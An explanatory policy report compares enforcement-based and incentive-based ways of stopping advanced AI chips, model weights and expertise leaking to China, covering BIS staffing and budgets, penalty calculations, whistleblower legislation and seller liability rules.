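# Catching Smugglers or Changing Firms' Incentives: How to Stop AI Technology Leaking to Rival States

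## AI technology leakage and the two approaches to stopping it

AI technology leakage occurs when AI chips, models or expertise reach a country that another government has tried to keep them from. Most of the debate concerns American technology and China. Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence for sales of the most powerful AI chips to anyone in China, but smugglers have still brought them in. Chinese firms have also rented restricted chips in other countries, and American officials accuse some of them of copying American models. A government can try to reduce leakage by catching the people responsible or by changing the incentives of the firms that make and sell the technology. Some people argue instead that the United States should sell China the chips legally, which would leave little demand for smuggled ones.

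### What can leak

These chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations in parallel. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. Training a leading model already took thousands or tens of thousands of GPUs in 2023, according to *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Because chips are physical goods, someone has to buy them, ship them across a border and receive them, and if the recipient is forbidden, someone usually has to lie about it. Officials use the term "diversion" for moving a controlled item from its declared buyer or location to a forbidden one.

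The American government gave military and human rights reasons for restricting chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release announcing the first broad controls, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), cites China's use of the chips in advanced weapons, military planning and logistics, and surveillance of its own citizens. The restrictions cover all of China because Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" has deepened and obscured the links between commercial technology firms and the armed forces, as Gregory Allen explains in *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Writing before the November 2024 election, Allen put the American share of the AI chips in Chinese data centres at more than 90 percent. This reliance on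 American chips gives the ban its force and also creates demand for ways around it.

Models leak differently because a trained model is a very large file of numbers, its weights, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it while the original stays where it was. A rival can also put many questions to a model and train another one on the answers, a technique known as distillation, without obtaining the weights. CNAS named two abilities of advanced models that bear on export controls: help with research towards biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks that run without human direction. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced unpublished American models to certain countries. The Trump administration never applied the rule and formally revoked it in November 2026, according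 to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026). The administration has instead intervened case by case. In June 2026 it directed the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, then lifted the order a few weeks later.

Expertise moves with people, for example when an engineer changes employers or a technician trains staff at a Chinese plant. Since October 2022 American citizens and companies have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at certain plants in China, even if they bring no American equipment. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, the rule on "U.S. persons" had traditionally covered work connected with weapons of mass destruction, and officials extended it by judging that advanced chips could support such weapons. If a foreign national sees controlled technology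 or source code inside the United States, the law may also treat this as a "deemed export" that needs a licence. Large gaps remain, and the Congressional Research Service counts the training of Chinese staff among the parts of the chip industry still open to China.

### Who writes the rules and who punishes

Export controls are laws that forbid sending listed goods, software or knowledge to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. AI chips are controlled as "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes how three US departments share the system. The State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury administers sanctions, and the Commerce Department handles dual-use goods through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Export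 Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS's controls a permanent legal basis.

A licence is permission to make a particular export. An exporter may need one because of what the item is, who will receive it or what the receiver will do with it. BIS publishes in advance whether it will presume approval of an application, presume denial or decide case by case. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can also control goods made in other countries with American technology or equipment. This rule matters a great deal because a company in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's chips.

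The Entity List is the BIS list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled American items without a licence. BIS began it in 1997 to warn exporters about buyers connected with weapons of mass destruction, and later widened the grounds to any activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, BIS usually reviews licence applications involving a listed organisation with a presumption of denial. However, a listing does not automatically extend to a separately incorporated subsidiary or sister company, although a company that serves as a front for a listed one is probably breaking the law. In September 2025 BIS wrote a rule to cover any firm at least half owned by listed organisations, then suspended it, currently until January 10, 2027, as part of trade talks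 with China. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that BIS listed in 2023. Inspur then reportedly set up a Californian subsidiary, Aivres, which reportedly shipped advanced American chips to Chinese users in Southeast Asia.

BIS can punish violations with civil fines. The Justice Department handles criminal cases, working with investigators from BIS and the Department of Homeland Security, and can seek prison sentences. BIS and the Justice Department can reach different results. Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*, describe a foreign company that reported its own violations, cooperated and reformed its practices. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, but BIS imposed a $36 million penalty over related exports to a party in China.

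### The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

On October 7, 2022, BIS began to require licences to sell China chips above a certain level of performance, equipment for making advanced chips, and items for supercomputers. The rule covered Nvidia's leading A100 and H100 chips. It also considered how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia was able to release versions for China, the A800 and H800, with that speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. BIS later judged that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train its R1 model, which startled investors in early 2025.

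The revision of October 17, 2023 closed this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explains that BIS replaced the test of data-exchange speed with a threshold for "performance density", roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. Licences were now also required for the A800 and H800, and for sales of controlled chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operated. BIS also extended the restrictions to the other countries under an American arms embargo, and required licences, with a presumption of approval, for exports to further countries that might serve as transit points. These two rules remain the basis of the system, although in 2026 the government began to license some sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China and restricted the rental of chips abroad.

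### Two approaches and a third position

The *enforcement approach* is to reduce leakage by detecting, prosecuting and blacklisting the people and front companies that carry it out. A broker who can resell a server in China at a large markup has reason to do so as long as the profit exceeds the punishment multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Investigators, end-use checks (visits by officials to confirm that goods are where the buyer declared) and shared intelligence all raise that chance. Allen argues for this approach in his essay, saying that the rules are sound but BIS has too few resources. BIS then had fewer than 600 employees and just under $200 million a year to oversee dual-use exports of every kind to every destination, while journalists had found at least eight chip-smuggling networks, each handling transactions worth more than $100 million. Allen asks for more agents, better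 data analysis and the kind of help intelligence agencies gave during the Cold War.

The *structural approach* means reducing leakage by changing the costs, duties and profits of the firms that make, sell, rent or use the technology. A seller earns the same margin on a chip whether it stays in the declared data centre or is sent on to China, whereas checking the customer carefully costs money and may lose the sale. American law generally holds the seller responsible for a later diversion only if it knew about the diversion or was aware that it was highly probable, so a seller can benefit from not knowing. Structural measures try to remove that benefit. CNAS's proposals for large orders included visits to the buyer's premises, approval of sales by staff in the United States, and contracts that require buyers to obtain a licence before reselling.

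Some tools belong to both approaches. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American manufacturer of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay BIS $252 million over 56 unlawful shipments to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, through a subsidiary in South Korea. The fine was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods, which were worth about $126 million. Imposing it was enforcement, but its purpose was largely structural, because it gives every other equipment maker a reason to watch its subsidiaries. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* reports that David Peters, the head of enforcement at BIS, complained that the present maximums are too low to deter offenders and "to create a culture of compliance in companies". Peters also noted that his office, with a budget of $87 million in fiscal year 2025, had generated $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties.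 The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* lists penalties of about $324 million for calendar year 2025 near the top of the bureau's achievements. These totals show that enforcement can pay for itself, but they are a poor measure of how many chips it kept out of China.

Few authors want only one approach. CNAS preferred measures that work at the point of sale and need little government money, because a handful of firms dominate the market while the number of chips abroad keeps growing. That reasoning is structural, but the same paper asked Congress for about $57 million more a year for BIS, most of it to modernise enforcement. The dispute is therefore about which approach should get priority for new funding and legislation. In December 2026, Congress was considering bills of both kinds. One would create a whistleblower programme for export violations, another would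 have the Commerce Department set standards for security mechanisms on chips, and a third would raise the maximum fine from two to four times the value of a transaction.

The third position, *legal supply*, holds that a Chinese company that can buy or rent good American chips under licence has less reason to pay a smuggler's markup for them. Its supporters usually add that sales keep American firms competitive and Chinese firms dependent on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) doubts the claim about dependence, finding that H200 sales help Chinese developers in the short term and do not appear to have altered China's drive to build its own chips. Even if legal supply did end smuggling, it would do so by letting China have some of what the controls were written to withhold, so defenders of the policy have to show that the trade-off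 is worthwhile.

### Where the positions part

The choice between the two approaches depends heavily on how concentrated the leakage is. If a few large operators account for most of it, a few successful cases could close the main routes. One such operator may be Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company that, according to the Congressional Research Service, reportedly provided $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to data centres that Chinese firms used. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that leakage was more scattered, and one of the three routes it identified was direct acquisition by Chinese universities and research institutions. Epoch AI, a research group, counted allegations of diverted or missing chips equal in computing power to almost 300,000 of Nvidia's H100s by the end of 2025. That total could come from a few very large deals or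 many small ones, and small deals are much harder for investigators to find than for sellers to screen.

Enforcement also depends on deterrence, because arresting a broker shrinks the trade only if nobody takes over the route, or if the replacement charges so much more for the risk that buyers give up. In 2023 CNAS thought independent entrepreneurs were behind most of the smuggling and expected larger, more organised efforts to follow. BIS made about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021, across all the goods it controls. Supporters of enforcement can take that figure as proof that nobody has seriously tried yet, and that a modest budget increase would considerably raise the risk to smugglers. Sceptics can reply that the chance of capture will stay low whatever Congress spends, because so much of the trade takes place outside American jurisdiction and BIS has struggled to inspect buyers in China.

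The structural approach instead assumes that firms respond to liability by preventing diversion. Nvidia's response to export controls shows that a company can adjust quickly to rules, but may do so in whatever way preserves the most sales. It designed new chips for China after the controls of 2022 and again after those of 2023, each time to fall just below the threshold. In November 2026, with Megaspeed under scrutiny, Nvidia reportedly told its cloud-computing customers to sell at least 51 percent of their services to firms outside China in future contracts. Pressure had changed the company's terms of business, but a customer could comply and still sell nearly half its capacity to Chinese firms. Experience with banks and other exporters offers some evidence on whether a legal duty would produce real checks or only better paperwork.

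This may change when nothing is shipped, as with remote access to chips. The Institute for Security and Technology describes limits on remote access as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how customers accumulate and use computing power over time. Customs officers have nothing to inspect, and often only the company renting out the chips can see who is using them. Similarly, the evidence of distillation is in the model developer's own records. This favours placing duties on firms. Leaks of expertise may instead favour prosecuting individuals, since an engineer who takes a trade secret to a new employer can be identified and charged, and no seller is involved.

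## The case for catching and punishing smugglers

Supporters of enforcement, such as Allen of CSIS, argue that American law already forbids most chip smuggling but the government barely enforces it. Lawfare's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) likewise calls for consistent use of existing rules more than new ones. The view has support in both parties, and the Republican chairman of the House China committee and its senior Democrat both back a bill to reward people who report export violations, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Strengthen AI Chip Export Control Enforcement*. Federal prosecutors have also brought some large cases. In the spring of 2026 they charged six people with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, as Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, notes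 in CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*.

### When smuggling stops paying

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people commit crimes when they expect to profit from them. Suppose that a smuggler gains G if a deal succeeds and loses F if the authorities punish it, and that the chance of punishment is p. Smuggling stops paying when

p × F > (1 − p) × G

The left side is the expected loss and the right side is the expected gain. F covers everything the smuggler loses when punished, including fines, confiscated goods and time in prison.

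*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites an order that one smuggler handled for $103 million. It covered about 2,000 chips, which would have cost some $50 million at $25,000 each, so the gain was around $53 million before expenses. To make this deal unprofitable on average, the penalty would have to exceed $159 million if the chance of punishment were 25 percent, or $477 million if it were 10 percent.

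The maximum civil fine, twice the value of the transaction, would be $206 million here. A criminal conviction can add a fine of $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison. The civil fine alone is enough if the chance of punishment is 25 percent, but less than half of what is needed at 10 percent. Congress is considering raising the maximum to four times the transaction's value, but the resulting $412 million would still be too little at 10 percent. Doubling the chance of punishment to 20 percent would achieve more, because the necessary penalty would fall to $212 million, roughly what the law already permits. That is a reason to seek more investigators before seeking higher fines.

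But the $103 million order was unusually profitable. Grunewald and Fist found that the median resale price in the cases journalists had uncovered was only 1.3 times the normal price. At that markup, the same chips would have sold for $65 million and earned the smuggler $15 million, a profit that a much smaller penalty could have outweighed.

| Chance of punishment | Penalty needed if the chips resell for $103 million | Penalty needed if they resell for $65 million |
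|---|---|---|
| 10% | $477 million | $135 million |
| 20% | $212 million | $60 million |
| 25% | $159 million | $45 million |
| *Maximum civil fine* | *$206 million* | *$130 million* |

Brokers who smuggle for a 30 percent markup therefore seem to put their chance of paying the maximum fine at about 10 percent or less. They may well be right, because BIS cannot collect $130 million from a shell company with no assets. The penalties that matter in such cases are prison for the people behind the company and the loss of the chips, and both require someone to find the people and the chips in time.

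### What BIS has to work with

In mid-2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 585 positions and a budget of $191 million for all its work, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). About 150 of its staff were criminal investigators. Those in the field handled an average of 23 cases each, while agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations typically had 6 to 10. BIS told Congress that this workload kept its agents from pursuing many potential violations. In the previous fiscal year it completed just over 1,440 end-use checks in 60 countries, somewhat more than in 2021.

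The bureau's staffing was weakest abroad, where it had 12 export control officers to make checks and work with local authorities. Grunewald and Fist found that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, although smugglers usually set up their front companies in East and Southeast Asia. BIS also reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers in 2024. Staffing has since improved somewhat. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas, and asked for 65.

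Congress has given BIS more money, but less than the administration wanted. For fiscal 2026 the White House first proposed $313 million and then formally requested $303 million. Senate appropriators offered $211 million, less than the House did, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Congress finally appropriated $235 million (Congressional Record, 2026). Yet in March 2025 the administration had itself blocked about $20 million, more than a tenth of the bureau's funds, as Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025) reported.

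For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 more agents (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*). The House bill would provide the full amount (House Appropriations Committee, *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*), and the Senate bill would provide $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. A stopgap measure keeps agencies at 2026 funding levels through December 11 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*).

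Published figures for the enforcement part of this budget differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. Grunewald and Fist give $55 million for 2024. According to the bureau's own accounts, that was only the portion counted as defence-related, and the whole enforcement budget was $86 million, close to the $87 million that David Peters gave for 2025. Kessler gives $122 million for fiscal 2026. Burnham assigns the same $122 million to 2025, probably because fiscal 2026 began in October 2025. The figure in the title of the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* is the increase that the White House first proposed for the entire bureau. For 2027, Kessler asked for $301 million for enforcement, while Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, gives about $255 million, which may again be the defence-related portion.

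Grunewald and Fist calculated that chip smugglers could spend more than 15 times as much on their operations as BIS could spend on stopping them. They assumed gross profits of $900 million a year, from 100,000 chips at a 30 percent markup, and divided by $55 million. With the full $86 million, the ratio is closer to 10. The comparison is rough either way, since smugglers presumably want to keep some of their profits, while BIS has to spread its money over every other controlled good. But smugglers would still have far more to spend than BIS.

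The administration says new agents would pay for themselves. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that fines would bring in far more than the nearly $152 million cost of the 290 agents and their support staff, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS reports that penalties have averaged $3.3 million a year per agent since 2012. That average depends on a few very large corporate settlements, such as the $1.19 billion that the Chinese telecoms company ZTE agreed to pay. In fiscal 2024, civil and criminal fines totaled less than $12 million, or under $80,000 per agent. Agents who pursue brokers and shell companies may prevent more smuggling than those who pursue large firms, but they will probably collect less money.

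A larger budget would not immediately produce experienced investigators. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that BIS's funding had roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 but that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan. The bureau has since lost many staff, which Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* lists among the reasons licensing slowed. The 2027 budget request would increase enforcement positions from 299 to 669, but recruits would need time to learn a technical field.

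### Better data and help from intelligence agencies

A case that The Information reported in 2024 illustrates the obstacles investigators face. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with a website and an email address, and rented space in a local data centre. The chips went to the data centre first, so that any Nvidia staff who came to inspect them would find them there, and were sent on to China some weeks later.

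A single visit could easily have missed this. An investigator with good data might have noticed that a company with no history was ordering $120 million of servers, or found the later shipment in trade records. CSIS researchers have proposed spending $25 million on data sets, a platform to analyse them and more analysts. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, also urged Congress to modernise the bureau's technology and hire more officers. Engineers are another bottleneck. Before prosecutors can bring charges, someone has to determine whether the item needed a licence, and BIS had 33 technical staff to do this for its 150 or so investigators. The 2027 request would add 38.

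Even good trade data usually doesn't track chips beyond the Chinese border. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China, so intelligence agencies may be the only ones able to find out where the chips went. Allen bases his call for their help on declassified CIA documents about the Cold War, and says their capabilities in this area have since withered. Grunewald and Fist want the Director of National Intelligence to make export enforcement a top priority for intelligence collection. They also propose a joint team of BIS investigators and intelligence analysts to map smuggling networks, trace their payments and warn of imminent shipments. BIS already has an intelligence unit, but it mainly helps review applications for export licences, which smugglers do not submit.

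The Lawfare article argues that such a team would let BIS prevent violations instead of punishing them afterwards. If officials stop a shipment, the smuggler loses both the goods and the profit, and China does not get the chips. The article attributes the lack of regular cooperation more to competing policy priorities within the government than to technical obstacles, although BIS also needs more secure offices and classified workstations. Prosecutors may also be unable to use intelligence in court without revealing how an agency obtained it. Intelligence may therefore be most useful for directing investigators to evidence that they can use.

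### Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

Grunewald and Fist expect most violations to occur in places such as Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan, where American agents cannot search a warehouse or arrest a broker on their own authority. BIS counts Singapore and Malaysia among its partners in preventing diversion and has posted officers in Singapore and Taipei. Taiwan is a transit point as well as a manufacturer. In one of the 2026 cases, prosecutors alleged that three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer had shipped servers to Chinese customers through the company's offices there.

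A partner government can act against smugglers for deceiving a supplier, even if it doesn't want to enforce American export controls. In early 2025, Singapore's police arrested three people suspected of misrepresenting the final destination of servers worth $390 million, which had gone to Malaysia. Prosecutors charged them with fraud.

Partners also have reasons to limit enforcement, since they earn money from data centres and from the trade passing through their ports. The United States can put some pressure on them by threatening to extend its chip restrictions to countries that smugglers use for transit. The threat may persuade a government to cooperate, but carrying it out would also hurt honest buyers there and reduce Nvidia's sales. Allen favours a more cooperative approach in which allies share information about what works and put more of their own resources into enforcement.

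### Paying insiders to report violations

Smuggling on this scale requires help from salespeople, freight agents, accountants and data centre staff, any of whom might report it for a large enough reward. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fine when their information leads BIS to collect more than $1 million. Foreigners would be eligible, and employees could sue employers who retaliated against them, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The fines would finance the programme. If BIS collected the maximum of $206 million on the $103 million order, an informant would receive about $21 million to $62 million.

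The proposed rewards for tips are modelled on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people since 2011. Like the proposal, the programme pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, so Grunewald and Fist infer that the tips contributed to penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion. These totals may overstate what the rewards achieved, because the commission might have discovered some of the violations anyway. Grunewald and Fist would go further and let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, as American law already allows in cases of fraud against the government.

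Rewards for informants would raise the chance of punishment without adding many agents, but they would work better against companies that can pay large fines, because informants receive a share only of what BIS collects. An employee of a large server maker or data centre operator could hope for millions, whereas someone who exposed a penniless shell company might get nothing. BIS would also need enough staff to follow up tips quickly, since long delays have made similar programmes less effective.

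A House committee approved its version of the bill by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed its own version unanimously in May, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner. The House then held the Senate's bill "at the desk", according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, meaning it had neither voted on the bill nor sent it to a committee. Congress had not enacted either version by early December.

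### When one smuggler replaces another

Arrests achieve little if someone else soon takes over the route. Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that a smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to uncover what it did.

Supporters of enforcement can answer that a shell company is the easiest part of a smuggling operation to replace. Smugglers also have to finance an order worth tens of millions of dollars, persuade a supplier to fill it and find a plausible place to install the servers. One smuggler told The Information that he obtained thousands of chips thanks to "strong personal relationships" with sales representatives at companies such as Dell and Supermicro. Such relationships are harder for a newcomer to acquire than a company registration. This is a reason to pursue brokers, financiers and complicit employees, and to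 seize the chips, instead of blacklisting one shell company after another.

In Becker's terms, an arrest deters other brokers only if it raises their estimate of p, and an isolated case may not do so. Burnham therefore urges the administration not to drop prosecutions in exchange for trade concessions from Beijing. Smugglers would learn from such a deal that even a successful investigation might not lead to punishment.

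Even if the added risk raised prices, some buyers might still pay. In mid-2025 Grunewald and Fist judged the best banned chip to be about seven times as powerful for training AI as the best chip China could legally import, and two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese chip. A rich company might have paid far more than an extra 30 percent for that advantage, so higher prices alone would mainly have excluded smaller buyers. In 2024 smuggled chips typically arrived within weeks and cost little more than legal ones. Longer waits and higher markups would suggest that replacements were becoming harder to find.

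## The case for changing what sellers gain and lose

Nvidia and the few manufacturers that build its AI chips into servers are much harder to replace than the brokers who smuggle them, because they cannot reopen under another name after a fine. Supporters of the structural approach want these companies to lose money when their products end up in China, or at least to stop earning more by checking buyers less carefully. Some advocates of prosecution partly agree. In his CyberScoop essay, Burnham blames smuggling on loopholes in federal law as well as weak enforcement.

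### From Nvidia to the user

Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy finished servers from companies such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, and others buy through distributors and resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists only a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. These distributors rarely deal with end users and instead supply resellers, which are mostly smaller firms scattered around the world.

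Grunewald's essay *How Banned AI Chips End Up in China* (2026) argues that chips can leak out of this chain without any American company breaking the law. Suppose Nvidia sells 2,400 chips to an American server maker, which builds them into 300 servers and sells those to a distributor. The distributor sells the servers to a reseller in Malaysia, which sells them to a new data centre company there. That company is a front, and it ships the servers to China. Each firm checks only its immediate customer. According to Avellar and Grunewald, this usually means collecting the customer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements, and sometimes comparing them with a local business register. The server maker checks a respectable distributor, the distributor checks a real reseller, and only the reseller deals with the front company.

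The controls still apply when foreigners resell the chips, so the front company has broken American law, and so has the reseller if it knew of the plan. BIS can fine a foreign firm on its own authority, but the Justice Department can't imprison anyone unless another government hands them over.

Checks of this kind also depend on honest answers. Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls 'Loopholes' Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* (2024) points out that forms alone cannot stop people with a large financial incentive to lie. In October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips, the indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers reached China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user paperwork. If the charges are true, the seller was part of the scheme, and only a check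 by its own suppliers could have exposed it.

### What a seller has to know

Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that parts of the rules already impose strict liability, meaning that a firm is liable whether or not it knew of the violation. These parts include the licence requirements for listed items, such as advanced chips, and the ban on unlicensed dealings with organisations on the Entity List. If Nvidia shipped banned chips straight to Shanghai without a licence, it would be liable whatever it believed. A seller's knowledge becomes important when it has made a lawful sale and somebody else diverts the goods.

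Since 1996 the regulations have defined "knowledge" to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer this awareness if a firm consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided them. Under *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS's guidance for exporters, a seller should first look for "red flags", such as a customer with little business background, a buyer who declines routine installation, or a freight company named as the final destination. If there are none, the seller may rely on what the customer has told it and has no duty to "go behind" those statements. If there are any, it has to investigate, and if it cannot explain them, it should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS.

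The guidance also forbids "self-blinding", which means blocking information that would normally reach the company. A company may not, for example, tell its sales staff to discourage customers from mentioning where the goods are going. BIS can attribute what one employee knows to the whole firm, and usually treats a policy of avoiding bad news as grounds for a harsher penalty. But the ban on self-blinding does not require a company to seek out information, so a server maker that never visits its distributor's customers has not violated it.

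BIS has reduced this gap by adding red flags specific to AI chips. An order whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain is now suspicious in itself. In May 2025 the bureau also flagged data centres that cannot confirm they have the power and cooling to run the chips, and companies renting out computing power that cannot confirm their users are not headquartered in China. It has also begun to use the full definition of knowledge in large cases. In July 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence agreed to pay $140 million over exports to China. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, notes that the BIS part of the settlement was based on what the company had "reason to know" as well as what it actually knew. A reseller could now hardly plead ignorance after filling a $120 million order from a company with no history. The distributor and the server maker further up the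 chain still could, because the suspicious facts never reached them.

Criminal cases are harder to prove because prosecutors have to show that the defendant acted wilfully, which in practice means knowing the conduct was illegal. They therefore look for evidence such as private messages. In a case that Fortune (2026) describes, a New York marketing executive allegedly drafted a pitch over WeChat for partners who could help move Nvidia chips to buyers in China, and called the business "lucrative". A salesperson who has doubts about a customer and keeps quiet leaves no such record.

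BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed treating a seller as knowing of a diversion if a reasonable person in its position would have thought one more likely than not. In return, a seller could report any red flags before shipping and explain how it had resolved them. If BIS agreed, it would not punish the seller over those red flags unless the seller had withheld something. BIS dropped the proposal in a 2006 notice of the same title, citing public comments and its own review of the existing rules. It had argued that the new wording would change little, because companies already treated "more likely than not" as a high probability. If so, changing the definition would probably do little today either. A bigger change would be to stop making liability for diversion depend on knowledge.

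### Why deeper checks do not pay

The Malaysian order that Liu reported in *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* was for 300 servers at an average of $400,000 each. Suppose a server maker receives ten orders of this size from unfamiliar data centre companies, two of which are fronts. If it earns 10 percent, or $12 million, on each, it will make $120 million by filling them all.

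Checking these customers more closely would cost little. Grunewald estimates in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that regular inspections could detect most diversion for about $2.5 million a year per million chips. That is $2.50 per chip, or $6,000 a year for an order of 2,400. A single seller would pay more per chip because it lacks the economies of scale behind this estimate, but even at $100,000 per order the checks would cost only $1 million in total.

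The larger cost is lost sales. The seller now turns away the two front companies, and perhaps one honest customer tires of waiting and buys from a competitor. The seller has given up $36 million in profit and spent $1 million, which leaves it with $83 million.

In return, the seller avoids the risk of a fine, but under the knowledge standard that risk is small. Suppose the authorities discover one diversion in ten and can prove the seller's knowledge in one in ten of those. The maximum civil fine for one such order is $240 million, so the expected fine is 1 percent of that, or $2.4 million for each front. The seller would give up $37 million to avoid expected fines of $4.8 million.

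Under strict liability, the authorities would not have to prove that the seller knew it was dealing with a front. The expected fine would therefore rise to $24 million for each front, or $48 million for both, and checking buyers would become more profitable than not checking.

A deposit could have a similar effect. Suppose the seller has to deposit $24 million for each order and gets it back once an inspection confirms that the servers are where they should be. If sellers lose the deposit on 90 percent of diverted orders, the expected loss on the two fronts is $43.2 million. This is almost as much as under strict liability, although the deposit is only a tenth of the maximum fine. The smaller sum is enough because investigators no longer have to discover the diversion; the seller has to show that none took place.

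| Rule | Expected profit without deeper checks | Expected profit with deeper checks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge standard | $115.2 million | $83 million |
| Strict liability | $72 million | $83 million |
| Deposit of $24 million per order, before interest | $76.8 million | $83 million |
| Strict liability, if the checks miss one of the two fronts | $72 million | $71 million |

These results depend on the assumptions. Under strict liability, checking pays only if the authorities discover more than about 8 percent of diversions, so this part of the structural approach still needs investigators. The threshold is higher for firms with larger profit margins. A company that earned 50 percent on each order would lose $181 million by checking, and the authorities would have to discover about 38 percent of diversions to make checking worthwhile. The quality of the checks is just as important. As the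 last row shows, a seller whose checks catch only one of the two fronts does slightly better by not checking.

A rule that applies to every seller would make checking cheaper for each of them. The impatient customer in the example left because a competitor asked fewer questions. If all sellers had to ask the same questions, the company would keep that customer and earn $95 million after its checks. Checking would then be more profitable than not checking once the authorities discovered about 5 percent of diversions. This is one reason to prefer a legal duty to voluntary promises, since a company that checks voluntarily loses business to competitors that don't check.

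### Gatekeepers, records and empty shells

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor mainly profited from but could have prevented. Examples of these gatekeepers include accountants whose clients commit fraud and employers who hire people without the right to work. Kraakman argues that such liability makes sense when penalties fail to deter the wrongdoers and the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to intervene. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost, and wrongdoers must be unable to turn to someone less scrupulous.

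AI chips fit the first part of this test well. Smugglers seem undeterred, and sellers profit from the orders they ought to refuse. Nvidia's dominance also helps, because a smuggler who wants its chips must get them from someone Nvidia supplied. But there are many resellers, and a front company rejected by one can try another. Gatekeeping is therefore likely to work best near the top of the supply chain, if firms there can find out enough about the buyers at the bottom.

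BIS already uses chip manufacturers in this way by requiring them to send quarterly reports on certain customers that design chips. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, the reports are meant to give officials a better view of those customers and so keep controlled chips from unwanted recipients.

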